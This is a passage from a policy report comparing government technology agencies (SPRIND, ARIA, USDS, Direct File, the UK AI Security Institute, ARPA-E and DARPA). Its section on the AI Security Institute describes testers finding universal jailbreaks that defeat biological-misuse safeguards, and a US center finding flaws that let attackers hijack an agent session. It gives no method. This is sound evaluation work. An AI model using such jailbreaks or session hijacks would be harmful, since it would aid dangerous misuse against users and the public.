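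The stages narrow the field much as DARPA's stealth competition did, except that a jury makes the cuts. This could work against SPRIND, which wants ideas that most experts would not have backed.

#### The bet on new methods

SPRIND wants companies that depart from the usual way of building large language models. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, says that "if we simply copy what the leading labs did five years ago," Europe will end up "five years behind." To qualify, a team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure, such as the amount of data or energy a system needs, or its ability to keep learning after training. SPRIND's call for applications, *THE VISION* (2026), excluded small improvements to existing designs.

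Some of the chosen teams are building "world models," which predict how a physical environment will change so that a robot can plan its movements. Others are working on systems that learn continuously from live measurements. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks (the numbers that determine how a network behaves), hoping to make language models much more efficient.

Costard is right that a copy made with a fraction of the money would stay behind, but a new method would not necessarily put Europe ahead. Suppose a team with €26.5 million finds a way to get ten times as much from its computing. It can now do what would once have cost €265 million. But if a rival with €1 billion learns the method, it can do what would once have cost €10 billion, and the gap between them is as wide as before. The team stays ahead only if it keeps the method secret, or if the method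 suits a product or field that the big companies neglect. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its success on it.

The final stage also ends only in autumn 2028, and the leading companies are looking for new methods too. Joshua Elliott's DARPA program on extracting causes from text began with a sound idea that was obsolete by the fourth year. Some of SPRIND's ten ideas will probably become obsolete as well, which is a good reason to fund ten and drop projects often.

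#### Money, computing and ownership

The most obvious objection is that €125 million is too little for ten teams. SPRIND's own announcement cites three companies that had each raised several times that total in the preceding months: AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion, and in London Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence $650 million. These were early rounds, before any of the companies had much to sell.

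Funding is especially tight in the first stage. A team that spent its whole €3 million on renting AI chips at €2.50 an hour each, and nothing on salaries, could run about 230 chips for the seven months, while frontier companies train models on tens of thousands or more. That is enough to show that an idea works on a small scale, but not whether it still works on a large one, which an investor with a billion euros would most want to know. Many promising ideas in AI have worked on a small scale and then failed on a large one.

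Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, answers that the money is "a launchpad, not the endgame." He wants Europe to have thirty such companies rather than three, and thinks the recent financing rounds have proved that European founders can raise billions. They have, but they also weaken the case for SPRIND's program, because a founder with a strong enough reputation can now get a billion dollars directly from investors without spending two years being judged by a jury. SPRIND's money is more useful to people with a good idea but no reputation, and those are the people a public agency should be looking for.

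The arrangements for computing are less settled. When SPRIND launched the initiative in *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025), it promised the teams 24 months of computing and infrastructure along with money and advice. The May 2026 call for applications offered money, coaching and access to experts, but did not repeat the promise of computing and infrastructure. SPRIND's announcements mention no public supercomputer set aside for the winners. A winner that reached frontier scale would have to buy its computing with the money it raised.

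SPRIND pays for the companies' early work but takes no shares, so they will belong to their founders and private investors. Even if the program succeeds completely and produces three laboratories, Germany will control none of them. Taking no shares makes the program attractive to founders, who can raise private money at any stage without a government agency among their shareholders. It also means that SPRIND will have no shareholder's vote if an American company offers to buy a winner, as Google did with DeepMind, then Britain's most promising AI company, in 2014. Otterbach hopes that European investors will hold the majority of shares in the new companies, but investors from elsewhere could supply the money for a billion-euro financing round.

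### ARIA's abandoned laboratory

Britain's ARIA also planned to fund a dedicated AI research organization, but with a narrower purpose. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which David Dalrymple designed, looks for ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job. For an AI that helps run an electricity grid, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise list of outcomes to avoid, such as blackouts. The AI then has to supply each plan with a proof that the risk of those outcomes stays below an agreed limit. Separate software, called the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks any plan that fails.

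ARIA set aside £18 million, less than SPRIND offers one finalist, for a single organization to develop the AI that would write such models and proofs. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the plan and put more of its effort into the mathematical tools, as the companies' general-purpose models were quickly getting better at mathematics and programming. A small laboratory would have spent its first year or two building capabilities that ARIA could soon buy from those companies.

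The retreat hurts ARIA less than it would hurt most funders, because a gatekeeper can check the proofs that a company's AI model writes, so ARIA can use the model without trusting it. But a valid proof protects people only if the model of the grid and the list of dangers are right. ARIA also depends on the companies to keep selling access, at a price it can afford and on terms that allow the work.

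## Technical teams that build inside government: the US Digital Service and its successors

ARIA could drop its planned laboratory because companies would sell it much the same capabilities. A government that doesn't want to depend on suppliers needs its own technical staff. The best-known American attempt to hire such staff was the US Digital Service (USDS), which sent small teams of engineers and designers into federal agencies to build and repair software.

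### The HealthCare.gov rescue

HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, opened on October 1, 2013, and crashed the same day. Contractors had spent over $300 million building it, according to Time magazine. In mid-October a group of engineers left their work at private companies to help, and about six weeks later the site was working well.

The U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* reports that nobody could follow a request through the whole system, so they couldn't tell which part was failing. Several companies had built the parts, and many errors arose where those parts met. The team brought in to fix the site pushed for monitoring software and put the companies' engineers in one place to solve problems together. These practices were ordinary at large internet companies, but the government had paid $300 million without getting them.

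The same account says over 8 million people had signed up by March 2014, though its timeline shows that only 5.3 million of them used HealthCare.gov. That was still a strong recovery for a site that had failed on its first day.

### Small teams, short stays and consent

In August 2014 the White House founded the US Digital Service (USDS) to repeat the HealthCare.gov rescue team's method elsewhere, and put Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from that team, in charge. The founders planned to hire ten people and worried that fewer than ten might apply. About 1,000 applied, according to USDS's *Our mission*. The staff grew to about 98 by November 2015 and 220 by October 2023.

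*Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the US Digital Service hired most of its people outside the competitive process, for two-year terms that could be renewed once. Its administrator said that avoiding permanent jobs kept new people and ideas coming in, much as former DARPA managers say of their own term limits. Few stayed the full four years. The average stay was 18 months, according to Government Executive (2018), so two engineers in succession could easily leave the same job before a three-year project ended.

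USDS belonged to the White House budget office, which gave it access to senior officials across the government, but it could not simply take over another agency's project. In its early years it usually had to approach agencies, and some were wary of outsiders who wanted to change how they worked. Its administrator, Mina Hsiang, said in Nextgov/FCW's *The White House’s tech team, 10 years after HealthCare.gov* (2023) that agencies by then mostly came to USDS. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, one team stayed for almost nine years and helped the department build a large technology office of its own.

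This reliance on consent also made it unclear who was in charge. By law, an agency's chief information officer has a leading role in its technology projects. GAO looked at four agencies with digital teams and found that only one had defined how its team should work with the chief information officer.

A sister group, 18F, did similar work at the General Services Administration. It had 173 staff in March 2016 and charged agencies for its staff's time, whereas USDS drew on the White House budget. The fees gave agencies an easy way to refuse and didn't cover 18F's costs, so the group lost $9.5 million in fiscal year 2015. But it delivered the first version of a site that tracks federal websites' security practices within six weeks of starting.

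The agencies seemed pleased with both groups. GAO surveyed the managers of 13 USDS projects, and all nine who answered were satisfied, as were 23 of the 26 who answered about 18F. Client satisfaction is weak evidence of results, though, and Powner reports that USDS had measured its progress on only one of its goals.

### Direct File, from pilot to suspension

Direct File, a free tax-filing program run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), offers better evidence because auditors followed it for two years. In May 2023 the Treasury told the IRS to test such a program the following spring. USDS lent about 29 people, and 18F also helped. The pilot opened on February 1, 2024, less than nine months after that instruction. It accepted only simple returns from residents of 12 states.

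| | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| Participating states | 12 | 25 |
| Taxpayers potentially eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
| Taxpayers who opened or used an account | 423,450 | 751,000 |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of submissions rejected | 27 percent | 12 percent |
| Cost reported by the IRS | $24.6 million | $16.2 million |

The reported costs are too low. TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found $8.8 million in pilot costs that the IRS had not counted. Of this, $7.3 million was the estimated cost of the USDS staff, or about $250,000 per person. Including the full $8.8 million, the pilot cost about $237 per accepted return. However, much of the spending went to development, and the cost per return fell from about $175 in the first season to $55 in the second, according to the IRS's incomplete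 figures.

The second season also cost much less than the $61.2 million the IRS had expected to spend, according to TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026). But 59 percent of the people who signed in that year never filed through the program. Some discovered they weren't eligible. Managers also blamed poor outreach and news reports in February 2025 that the program had already ended.

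The Treasury suspended Direct File in October 2025. The Treasury Department (2025) noted that the program had handled less than 0.5 percent of the country's 146 million returns. That comparison is somewhat unfair because most taxpayers could not use Direct File, but even among those the IRS considered eligible, fewer than one in a hundred filed through it. The team had quickly built a working product and improved it in its second year, but it had not persuaded many people to use the product and had no say in whether the program survived.

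### Converted by a single order

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14158. It renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, after the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and moved it out of the budget office. The order also required agencies to set up DOGE teams and to give the service, which had previously depended on invitations from agencies, full access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

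The new leadership dismissed about 40 of the old staff in mid-February. On February 25, another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to endanger government systems or dismantle public services. Four days later the General Services Administration closed 18F, which had roughly 90 employees, as part of wider cuts.

None of this required a vote in Congress, because no law had established either group. Congress had funded USDS, but the White House had created the office and could change its purpose. USDS was easy to convert for the same reasons it had been fast. Its staff were on short appointments, its leaders could hire outside the usual process, and it already worked inside other agencies. A law offers some protection, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, although the undersecretary still ran that unit himself for several months.

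The order's defenders can fairly say that an elected president should be able to direct a White House office. But the consequences would be much larger for an agency that hosted frontier AI. Engineers who objected to a new purpose could resign, as the 21 did, but whoever took over would still have the trained model and the computers.

DOGE formally shut down on July 4, 2026, the end date in the order. Mion (2026) reports in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that it claimed $215 billion in savings but fell far short of its original goals. The order set the end date for a temporary organization inside the renamed service and set none for the service itself.

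### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, after pushing almost 20,000 technology workers out of government, the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit mostly early-career replacements. Recruits serve two-year terms, which agencies can extend to four. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, and agencies hire them. Some recruits work in separate Tech Force teams, and others join existing offices.

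Tech Force aimed to hire a first group of 1,000 technologists, perhaps as early as the end of March. By mid-May, 10 people had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The number reached about 60 in June and about 500 on November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the target and more than twice the staff USDS had after nine years, but only enough to replace roughly one in forty of the technology workers who had left.

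Special hiring powers did not remove all the delays. Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, told Nextgov/FCW in May that he was "learning the government hiring process does take time." Agency personnel offices were unsure which rules applied, and the Energy Department's chief information officer complained that it took a long time to bring people in after they were selected. Another official wrote in a post that the preference for veterans made Tech Force hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave.

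The Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, which is generous for beginners. The Digital Corps, an older program for young technologists, started its Washington fellows at $86,000. One person familiar with the Tech Force said its applicants lacked the experience usual at their pay grade, and wondered how their new colleagues would react.

The program also aims to recruit experienced managers from about 40 partner companies, who would take unpaid leave to work for the government. Taking leave instead of resigning could let them keep their unvested shares, but if any of those shares vested, or became fully theirs, during government service, that might break the law against outside pay.

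In March 2026 the Justice Department largely removed this obstacle. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that such shares can generally keep vesting during government service if the company awarded them earlier for private-sector work and treats employees on other kinds of leave the same way. The opinion assumes that recruits will stay out of any matter that affects their company. Kupor's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) argues that without this ruling the law would have been an "existential challenge" for the program, since almost everyone it wanted from industry had unvested shares.

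Ethics experts were skeptical of the arrangement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). They have reason to be, because someone who expects to return to a company and whose wealth rises with its share price has divided loyalties, even after promising to avoid its contracts. The risk is fairly small for a junior engineer repairing a benefits system, the kind of recruit the opinion was written for. The opinion assumes standard pay packages at a large public company and government work on separate projects, with no policymaking role. It does not address start-up shares or executive pay. It is therefore least useful for a senior AI researcher who would direct a government program and choose its suppliers.

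The Tech Force has shown that the government can still attract hundreds of young engineers after a year of mass departures, but it has so far attracted few people who have run large technical projects. By May, only three or four company managers were joining.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government employs frontier AI researchers. In 2023 it set up a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose AI models, chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its main job was to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks.

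The institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry, and its employees are civil servants. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute advertised most technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of ordinary civil-service pay. The top salary in that range is less than half the most DARPA can pay.

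The institute's researchers have priority access to public computing, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced AI chips. Isambard-AI is large enough for many experiments on smaller models, but the institute shares it with other British researchers, and frontier companies train their models on far more chips. When the institute tests a company's newest model, the model normally stays on computers the company controls.

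Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, sometimes before release and sometimes with certain safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the models can do. No British law requires this, so a company can decide how early the testers start, how long they have and how much they learn about the model's design. The company gets expert testing and the government gets early warning, but the government would have little recourse if a company stopped cooperating.

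The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests in which its experts tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. They looked for a "universal jailbreak," a way of writing requests that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. Finding one took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, but the experts succeeded both times, as they had with every system they had tested. The institute could tell the company what it had found, but only the company could repair the model or delay its release.

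The institute also wrote Inspect, free software that companies and other researchers use to test AI models, and it creates simulated computer networks for models to attack. It pays outside scientists to study how to keep AI systems under control. Its staff sometimes modify smaller models for research, but it does not train a general-purpose model to compete with those of the leading companies.

Like USDS, the institute has no law of its own defining its purpose, so a minister could change its focus by announcement. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. Most of its technical work continued, so the change was much milder than the one at USDS.

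The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar history but started with less money. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to focus on national security risks, voluntary standards and American competitiveness. Even a small staff can do useful testing. In 2025 the center examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two weaknesses that together could have let an attacker take control of the session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

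### Testing a model and training one

Irving, Leung and their colleagues are good evidence that some people with frontier experience will accept a government salary. The usual reply is that testing or repairing a system is much less work than creating it, and the examples above support this. The HealthCare.gov team needed about six weeks because contractors had already written most of the site. The British experts needed seven hours to get past the safeguards of a model that a company had spent months building with enormous computing power.

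Direct File weakens the reply a little, because a government team helped create something new quickly. But the IRS already had systems for receiving and processing tax returns, and the team used well-understood methods, so it didn't need to do new research or buy thousands of chips to make the software work.

People also join the institute in London because they can study unreleased models from several rival companies and advise a government on them, which no single company can offer. A government laboratory that trained its own model would lose much of this appeal, because its staff would do the same kind of work as those at OpenAI or Google, and companies might be reluctant to show their unreleased models to a competitor. The institute's success at recruiting a hundred or so evaluators is therefore weak evidence that a government could recruit a full development staff.

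The evaluators could help an agency a lot even if it only wanted to fund frontier work. Few contracting officers know which protections to write into an other transaction agreement for a frontier model, but people who have tested several would know to ask for a version without safeguards, enough time to test it before release, and records of how the company trained it.

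## What evaluations have found, and why some copies failed

A research funder may wait decades to learn whether a program worked, while Britain's AI testers can learn within hours whether a model's safeguards hold. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) illustrates the delay with data storage. Magnetic tape and disks took more than 40 years of development to store more information per dollar than printed paper, and in the mid-1980s progress on tape seemed to have stalled.

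Great successes are also rare, so a short record is almost useless for judging an agency. Suppose an agency runs 50 programs in a decade, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of producing something as important as the internet. The chance that the agency goes the whole decade without such a success is about 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent for an agency whose programs are half as likely to succeed.

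Written histories don't fill the gap, because people prefer to write about successes like the internet. Yerger recalls projects they tend to skip, including research on the paranormal and a mechanical elephant for carrying loads. Project AGILE, which developed weapons and chemical agents for the Vietnam War, lasted more than a decade despite gross mismanagement, partly because it was secret. Its manager went to prison for embezzlement. Even careful historians depend on the people they can reach. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, a 2019 collection, Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge that they personally knew key figures in some of their cases, and that many of the cases date from unusual periods for DARPA.

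### ARPA-E's first start-ups

The best quantitative studies are of ARPA-E. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that won funding from the agency in 2010. It compared them with start-ups that ARPA-E had turned down, start-ups funded by the Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), and other clean-technology start-ups. The sample had 1,287 companies, all founded between 2005 and 2010.

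The comparison with rejected applicants is fairly demanding because it includes only companies whose proposals ARPA-E had publicly "encouraged." The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, then repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched companies. The table shows the matched results, with the other clean-technology start-ups as the baseline.

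| Group | Patents, 2011–2014 | Venture capital, 2011–2017 | Survival to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by ARPA-E | About twice the baseline rate | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Turned down by ARPA-E | No clear difference | About a tenth of the baseline | Lower |
| Funded by EERE | No clear difference | About 1.8 times the baseline | No clear difference |

The patent result is solid for such a small group, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.2 times the baseline rate. Government money alone does not explain it, since EERE's companies showed no such gain. ARPA-E's close supervision may have made its companies more inventive, or its managers may have been good at spotting inventive companies. Or the managers may simply have encouraged companies to file patents, which ARPA-E likes to publicize.

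The business results are much less certain. For ARPA-E's start-ups, the confidence interval for venture capital runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times the baseline, which is compatible with a modest loss or a very large gain. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* therefore went slightly too far in reporting that the start-ups fared no better than companies that had never applied. They were no more likely than the baseline group to be sold or listed on a stock exchange, but 25 companies are too few to rule out a real difference.

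The companies that ARPA-E rejected did very badly. The awards may have rescued risky companies that would otherwise have struggled in the same way, or ARPA-E's managers may have recognized the weakest applicants and turned them down. Goldstein and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because ARPA-E did not assign the awards at random.

A partial lottery could separate them. The agency would choose at random among proposals its managers considered equally good, then compare winners with losers. The Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy already use lotteries to settle close decisions (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025, *Funding Breakthrough Research*). ARPA-E could use a lottery among proposals that would fill the same role, even if its managers object that they choose projects to complement one another.

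### "Not failing"

Congress ordered the National Academies to assess whether ARPA-E was achieving its goals after six years. About half of its projects had published peer-reviewed research, 13 percent had obtained patents, and a quarter had attracted further funding. By early 2016, ARPA-E counted 36 new companies and more than $1.25 billion in private money for 45 projects. As with In-Q-Tel's ratio of private to public money, nobody knows how much of that investment would have happened without the agency.

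The National Academies concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing" and did not need reform. This was a limited endorsement, because the committee said that such an early assessment could reach strong conclusions only if an agency was in an extreme state, such as doing very badly. The committee thought a full comparison of costs and benefits was impossible with the available data, and advised ARPA-E to follow its projects for at least ten years after funding ended. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at such an agency.

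For the assessment, Goldstein compared ARPA-E's awards with those of EERE and the Energy Department's Office of Science. She and Venkatesh Narayanamurti later published a study of nearly 4,000 awards, which found that the odds of producing both a scientific paper and a patent were at least five times higher at ARPA-E. This is good evidence that the agency funds work between pure science and product development, as Congress intended, but it does not show that the inventions were valuable.

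### Missing records in the Defense Department

DARPA is about fifty years older than ARPA-E, but its records were not good enough for GAO, Congress's auditor, to measure its results. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. DARPA had defined and recorded transitions so inconsistently that GAO could not calculate how many of the programs had achieved one.

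GAO examined ten randomly chosen DARPA programs and identified four factors that helped a technology reach users. The two most important were military or commercial demand and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest, and both were usually visible when a program began. The other two, working with likely users and meeting clear technical goals, helped later. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, but because they were chosen at random, they are better evidence than a collection of famous successes.

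GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, left it largely to program managers and gave them little training. Stephen Welby, a senior Pentagon research official, countered that transition was a "key focus," according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data. The Defense Department did none of these. Its objection to standard training had some merit, since managers stay only a few years and their programs differ greatly. But that does not excuse its poor records of what happened to 150 programs.

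GAO reported in February 2025 that the Defense Innovation Unit also lacked the performance goals and measures to assess whether its latest strategy was working. Counting prototypes and follow-on contracts is easier than finding out whether the military fights better because of them. Owen West's promised scorecards will help only if they measure that effect.

It is too early to judge ARPA-H's medical results because most of its programs have not had time to produce a treatment that patients can use. GAO's 2024 review covered the agency's hiring.

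### Do ordinary funders avoid bold research?

The case for ARPA-style agencies assumes that ordinary grant-making turns away unusual ideas. There is stronger evidence for this than there is that the agencies solve the problem. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score. With an overall success rate of 21.4 percent, this cut their chances by 7 to 9 percent. The penalty seems to have come from the panel discussions, and an ARPA-style program manager can overrule a panel.

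Franzoni and Veugelers review similar findings from American, Swiss and European funders. But they caution that many novel proposals have no potential for a breakthrough, and that nobody has yet shown that accepting more risk produces more breakthroughs.

Giving officials discretion does not guarantee they will take risks either. From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, let its program directors award small exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation found that the grants were very successful at producing important new science, but that the directors spent only a small part of the money available for them. The directors were permanent or visiting officials in an ordinary grant agency, where a strange project could be hard to defend. A new agency that copies DARPA's powers also needs leaders who will defend managers when unusual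 projects fail.

### The conditions for a successful copy

*Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, sets out when an ARPA-style agency is worth creating. Its managers need authority to design programs, select projects and change or stop them, and the agency needs freedom from ordinary administrative rules. The research should serve a practical mission, in a field where the technology is young enough for large improvements and good ideas are not reaching people who could fund or use them.

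These conditions explain much of why some copies struggled. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created an agency, HSARPA, and authorized $500 million for its research fund in the first year. But HSARPA sat inside the new department's science directorate, whose leaders controlled its budget and priorities. After the September 11 attacks, they wanted equipment for airports, ports and borders as soon as possible. A reorganization in 2006 left HSARPA with only a small share of the directorate's research.

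Although HSARPA was named after DARPA, its program managers lacked the authority of their DARPA counterparts and could not plan and protect long programs. Much of the work involved improving existing detectors rather than developing young technologies. These problems mattered more than any lack of a customer, since HSARPA had a mission and many potential users.

ARPA-I, the transport agency, has lacked money more than legal authority. Congress initially gave it only about $3 million, less than the cost of two average ARPA-E projects. Its staff consulted 280 experts, first at a meeting in Washington and then at four workshops around the country from September 2023 to June 2024. The Federation of American Scientists, which helped run the workshops, said the agency's research priorities were waiting for it to be "fully resourced."

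The consultation was sensible preparation, but it could not replace funded programs. One of ARPA-I's first projects, X-BRIDGE, is meant to produce bridges that take half as long to build, cost half as much and last twice as long. State and local governments own most American bridges, so even if a design succeeded, many buyers would have to agree to use it, each with its own engineers and reasons for caution. ARPA-I has not had enough money or time for anyone to judge whether the model suits transport.

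### Attempts to abolish ARPA-E

ARPA-E's problem has been political. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed cutting its budget from $290 million to $20 million, which would have closed it down, according to News India Times' *Trump wants to cut this energy innovation program*. The National Academies published their assessment of the agency soon afterward, and *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill* (Marshall, 2017) presented it as a rebuttal. Congress gave the agency $353 million for fiscal year 2018 and raised that to $427 million by 2021, despite further proposals to eliminate it.

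In 2017 the Energy Department withheld $91 million of ARPA-E's existing money before Congress had decided on the proposed cut. GAO ruled that this was illegal, and the department released the money. ARPA-E's own line in the federal budget therefore protected it. Congress rejected the request for 2026 in favor of a smaller cut, and it may also reject the latest request, a similar one for 2027.

The White House budget office argued that private investors were better placed to fund ARPA-E's research and bring it to market. Investors interviewed by GAO said they generally avoided projects based on unproven technology, and one public company wanted a return of at least 20 percent a year. Yet 56 percent of the start-ups ARPA-E funded in 2010 already had venture capital. Investors may have backed these companies but not their riskiest projects, which ARPA-E is supposed to fund. Still, the figure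 raises the question of how often the agency pays for work that would have gone ahead anyway.

Yerger attributes some of ARPA-E's weakness to its structure. Support staff outnumber its program managers, which he thinks encourages procedure, though DARPA's program managers also rely heavily on support staff. He also argues that relying on the Energy Department for money threatens the agency's independence. This is only partly convincing, since Congress has repeatedly protected ARPA-E from the department's leaders.

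### Two explanations of DARPA, and why a customer matters

People who want to copy DARPA disagree about what made it successful. Ben Reinhardt, an engineer who later founded a research nonprofit inspired by it, emphasizes small size, trust in program managers and freedom from outside scrutiny. Yerger reports that, by Reinhardt's count, more than 70 percent of the "outlier successes" drawn from DARPA's own list of achievements came before 1972, when Congress tightened oversight. The agency's 14 years before that change made up less than a quarter of its life at the time of the count, so it produced these successes at a yearly rate at least eight times the later one.

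This is suggestive, but several other things changed after 1972. Older inventions have had longer to become famous, computing was a new field in the 1960s, and the Cold War made bold spending easier to defend. Reinhardt also estimates that experienced engineers at large technology companies now earn at least twice what DARPA pays, compared with a gap of about 20 percent in the 1960s. Removing oversight would not restore these other conditions, and the early agency's freedom also allowed harmful work such as Project AGILE.

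William Bonvillian, a former Senate adviser who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts more weight on DARPA's connections. In his account, DARPA starts with a capability someone needs, works backward to the research that might provide it, and keeps links to people who can finance the later stages. He compares such an organization to an island with a bridge to the mainland, because its researchers need both distance from the bureaucracy and a senior official who can bring their results back into it.

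Reinhardt's account fits HSARPA's failure well, because HSARPA's managers had users but little freedom. Bonvillian's account explains more of ARPA-E's difficulty. ARPA-E's managers can choose unusual projects, but the Energy Department does not buy the country's power plants and car batteries. DARPA serves the Defense Department, which buys equipment in huge quantities and will sometimes pay far more than a commercial customer would for better performance.

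A new generator might make electricity at twice the usual cost but need half as much fuel. A utility has little reason to buy it, because its customers cannot tell one generator's electricity from another's. An army that moves fuel through dangerous territory might pay the extra cost, and its early orders would let the manufacturer build more units, learn from them and lower the price. Without such a buyer, the company must find investors for a factory before anyone has shown that the product will sell. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that governments could help such companies by funding demonstrations and buying their products.

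Besides the ten DARPA programs, GAO examined a Pentagon program for quickly adopting new technology and found that having a committed military user at the start helped projects succeed. In another review, officials told GAO that written transition agreements helped hold the parties to their promises.

The Pentagon itself contains several customers, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each plan their own budgets. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the research office overseeing DARPA has limited influence over those budgets. The office lacks the legal power to certify that they match the department's priorities, and GAO asked Congress to consider granting it. A program manager can therefore satisfy the Pentagon's technology chief and still find that no service has set aside money for the product.

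Ready customers are good at turning a working prototype into something people use, but they may be poor judges of research that has no obvious use yet. HSARPA's users mostly wanted better versions of equipment they already had. J. C. R. Licklider, the DARPA manager whose work led toward the internet, had a vision only loosely tied to a military need.

### From choosing projects to running a laboratory

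The evidence moderately supports letting expert managers choose early research. The evidence that this leads to successful companies or widely used technologies is much weaker.

All of these studies concern research that agencies paid others to do. ARPA-E's projects were also fairly small, so a manager who chose badly could cut a project and give the money to another. Franzoni and Veugelers note that funding in stages works best when a project can start small and be tested quickly, which is uncommon in natural sciences that need expensive equipment. An agency that had built a large computing center could not abandon it so cheaply, and patent counts would not measure the agency's ability to keep the machines running or protect a trained model from theft.

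DARPA managed very large programs at first but soon lost them. *The DARPA Model* describes how DARPA's space work moved to NASA shortly after DARPA was founded, and about half of DARPA's staff left for NASA or returned to the armed services. A few years later, the Pentagon's research chief ordered DARPA to transfer missile defense, its second-largest original program, to the Army, over the objections of some DARPA managers. DARPA became the small, flexible agency that other governments now copy partly because larger organizations took over its biggest programs.

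## DARPA's own large AI programs since 1983

DARPA lost its space and missile defense programs to larger organizations, but in 1983 it started another big program, to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) puts the program's cost at $1,000,417,775.68 over ten years, a figure Roland got from the Defense Department through a freedom-of-information request. Consumer prices have risen about 2.8-fold since 1988, the middle of the program, so this is roughly $2.8 billion in 2026 dollars. The average of $280 million a year would be 6 or 7 percent of DARPA's present budget.

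DARPA commissioned the historians Roland and Shiman to write their book, but funding ended after a new office director decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files and found better documents in the garages and attics of former employees. Their account is therefore independent but incomplete.

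### One plan for chips, computers and software

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols and then ran DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). He thought chips, computer designs and AI software were ready for large advances, and that together these advances could produce machines that see, hear, speak and reason. He drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared equipment and services for researchers at the bottom, then chips, computers and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. The machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions per second.

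Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the plan to Congress and the military. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he succeeded largely because he was willing to name specific products, which Kahn considered pointless because nobody could predict what the research would produce. Cooper chose a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy. It also helped that President Reagan was raising defense spending and that Japan had alarmed Congress by announcing a national AI program, the Fifth Generation.

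The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic computing*, promised "a new generation of machine-intelligence technology." It included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, which did not fit together well because Kahn wanted to see what the research produced before deciding what to build, while the timetable required each piece to be ready by a certain date. The Army's vehicle needed software that could interpret camera images, the software needed a much faster computer, and the computer needed new chips. If each of these four layers had an independent 70 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four would be ready was 24 percent.

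### Changing managers and shrinking budgets

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, and none lasted long. Lynn Conway, whom DARPA hired to carry out the plan, soon clashed with Kahn. Conway, Kahn and Cooper left within months of one another in 1985.

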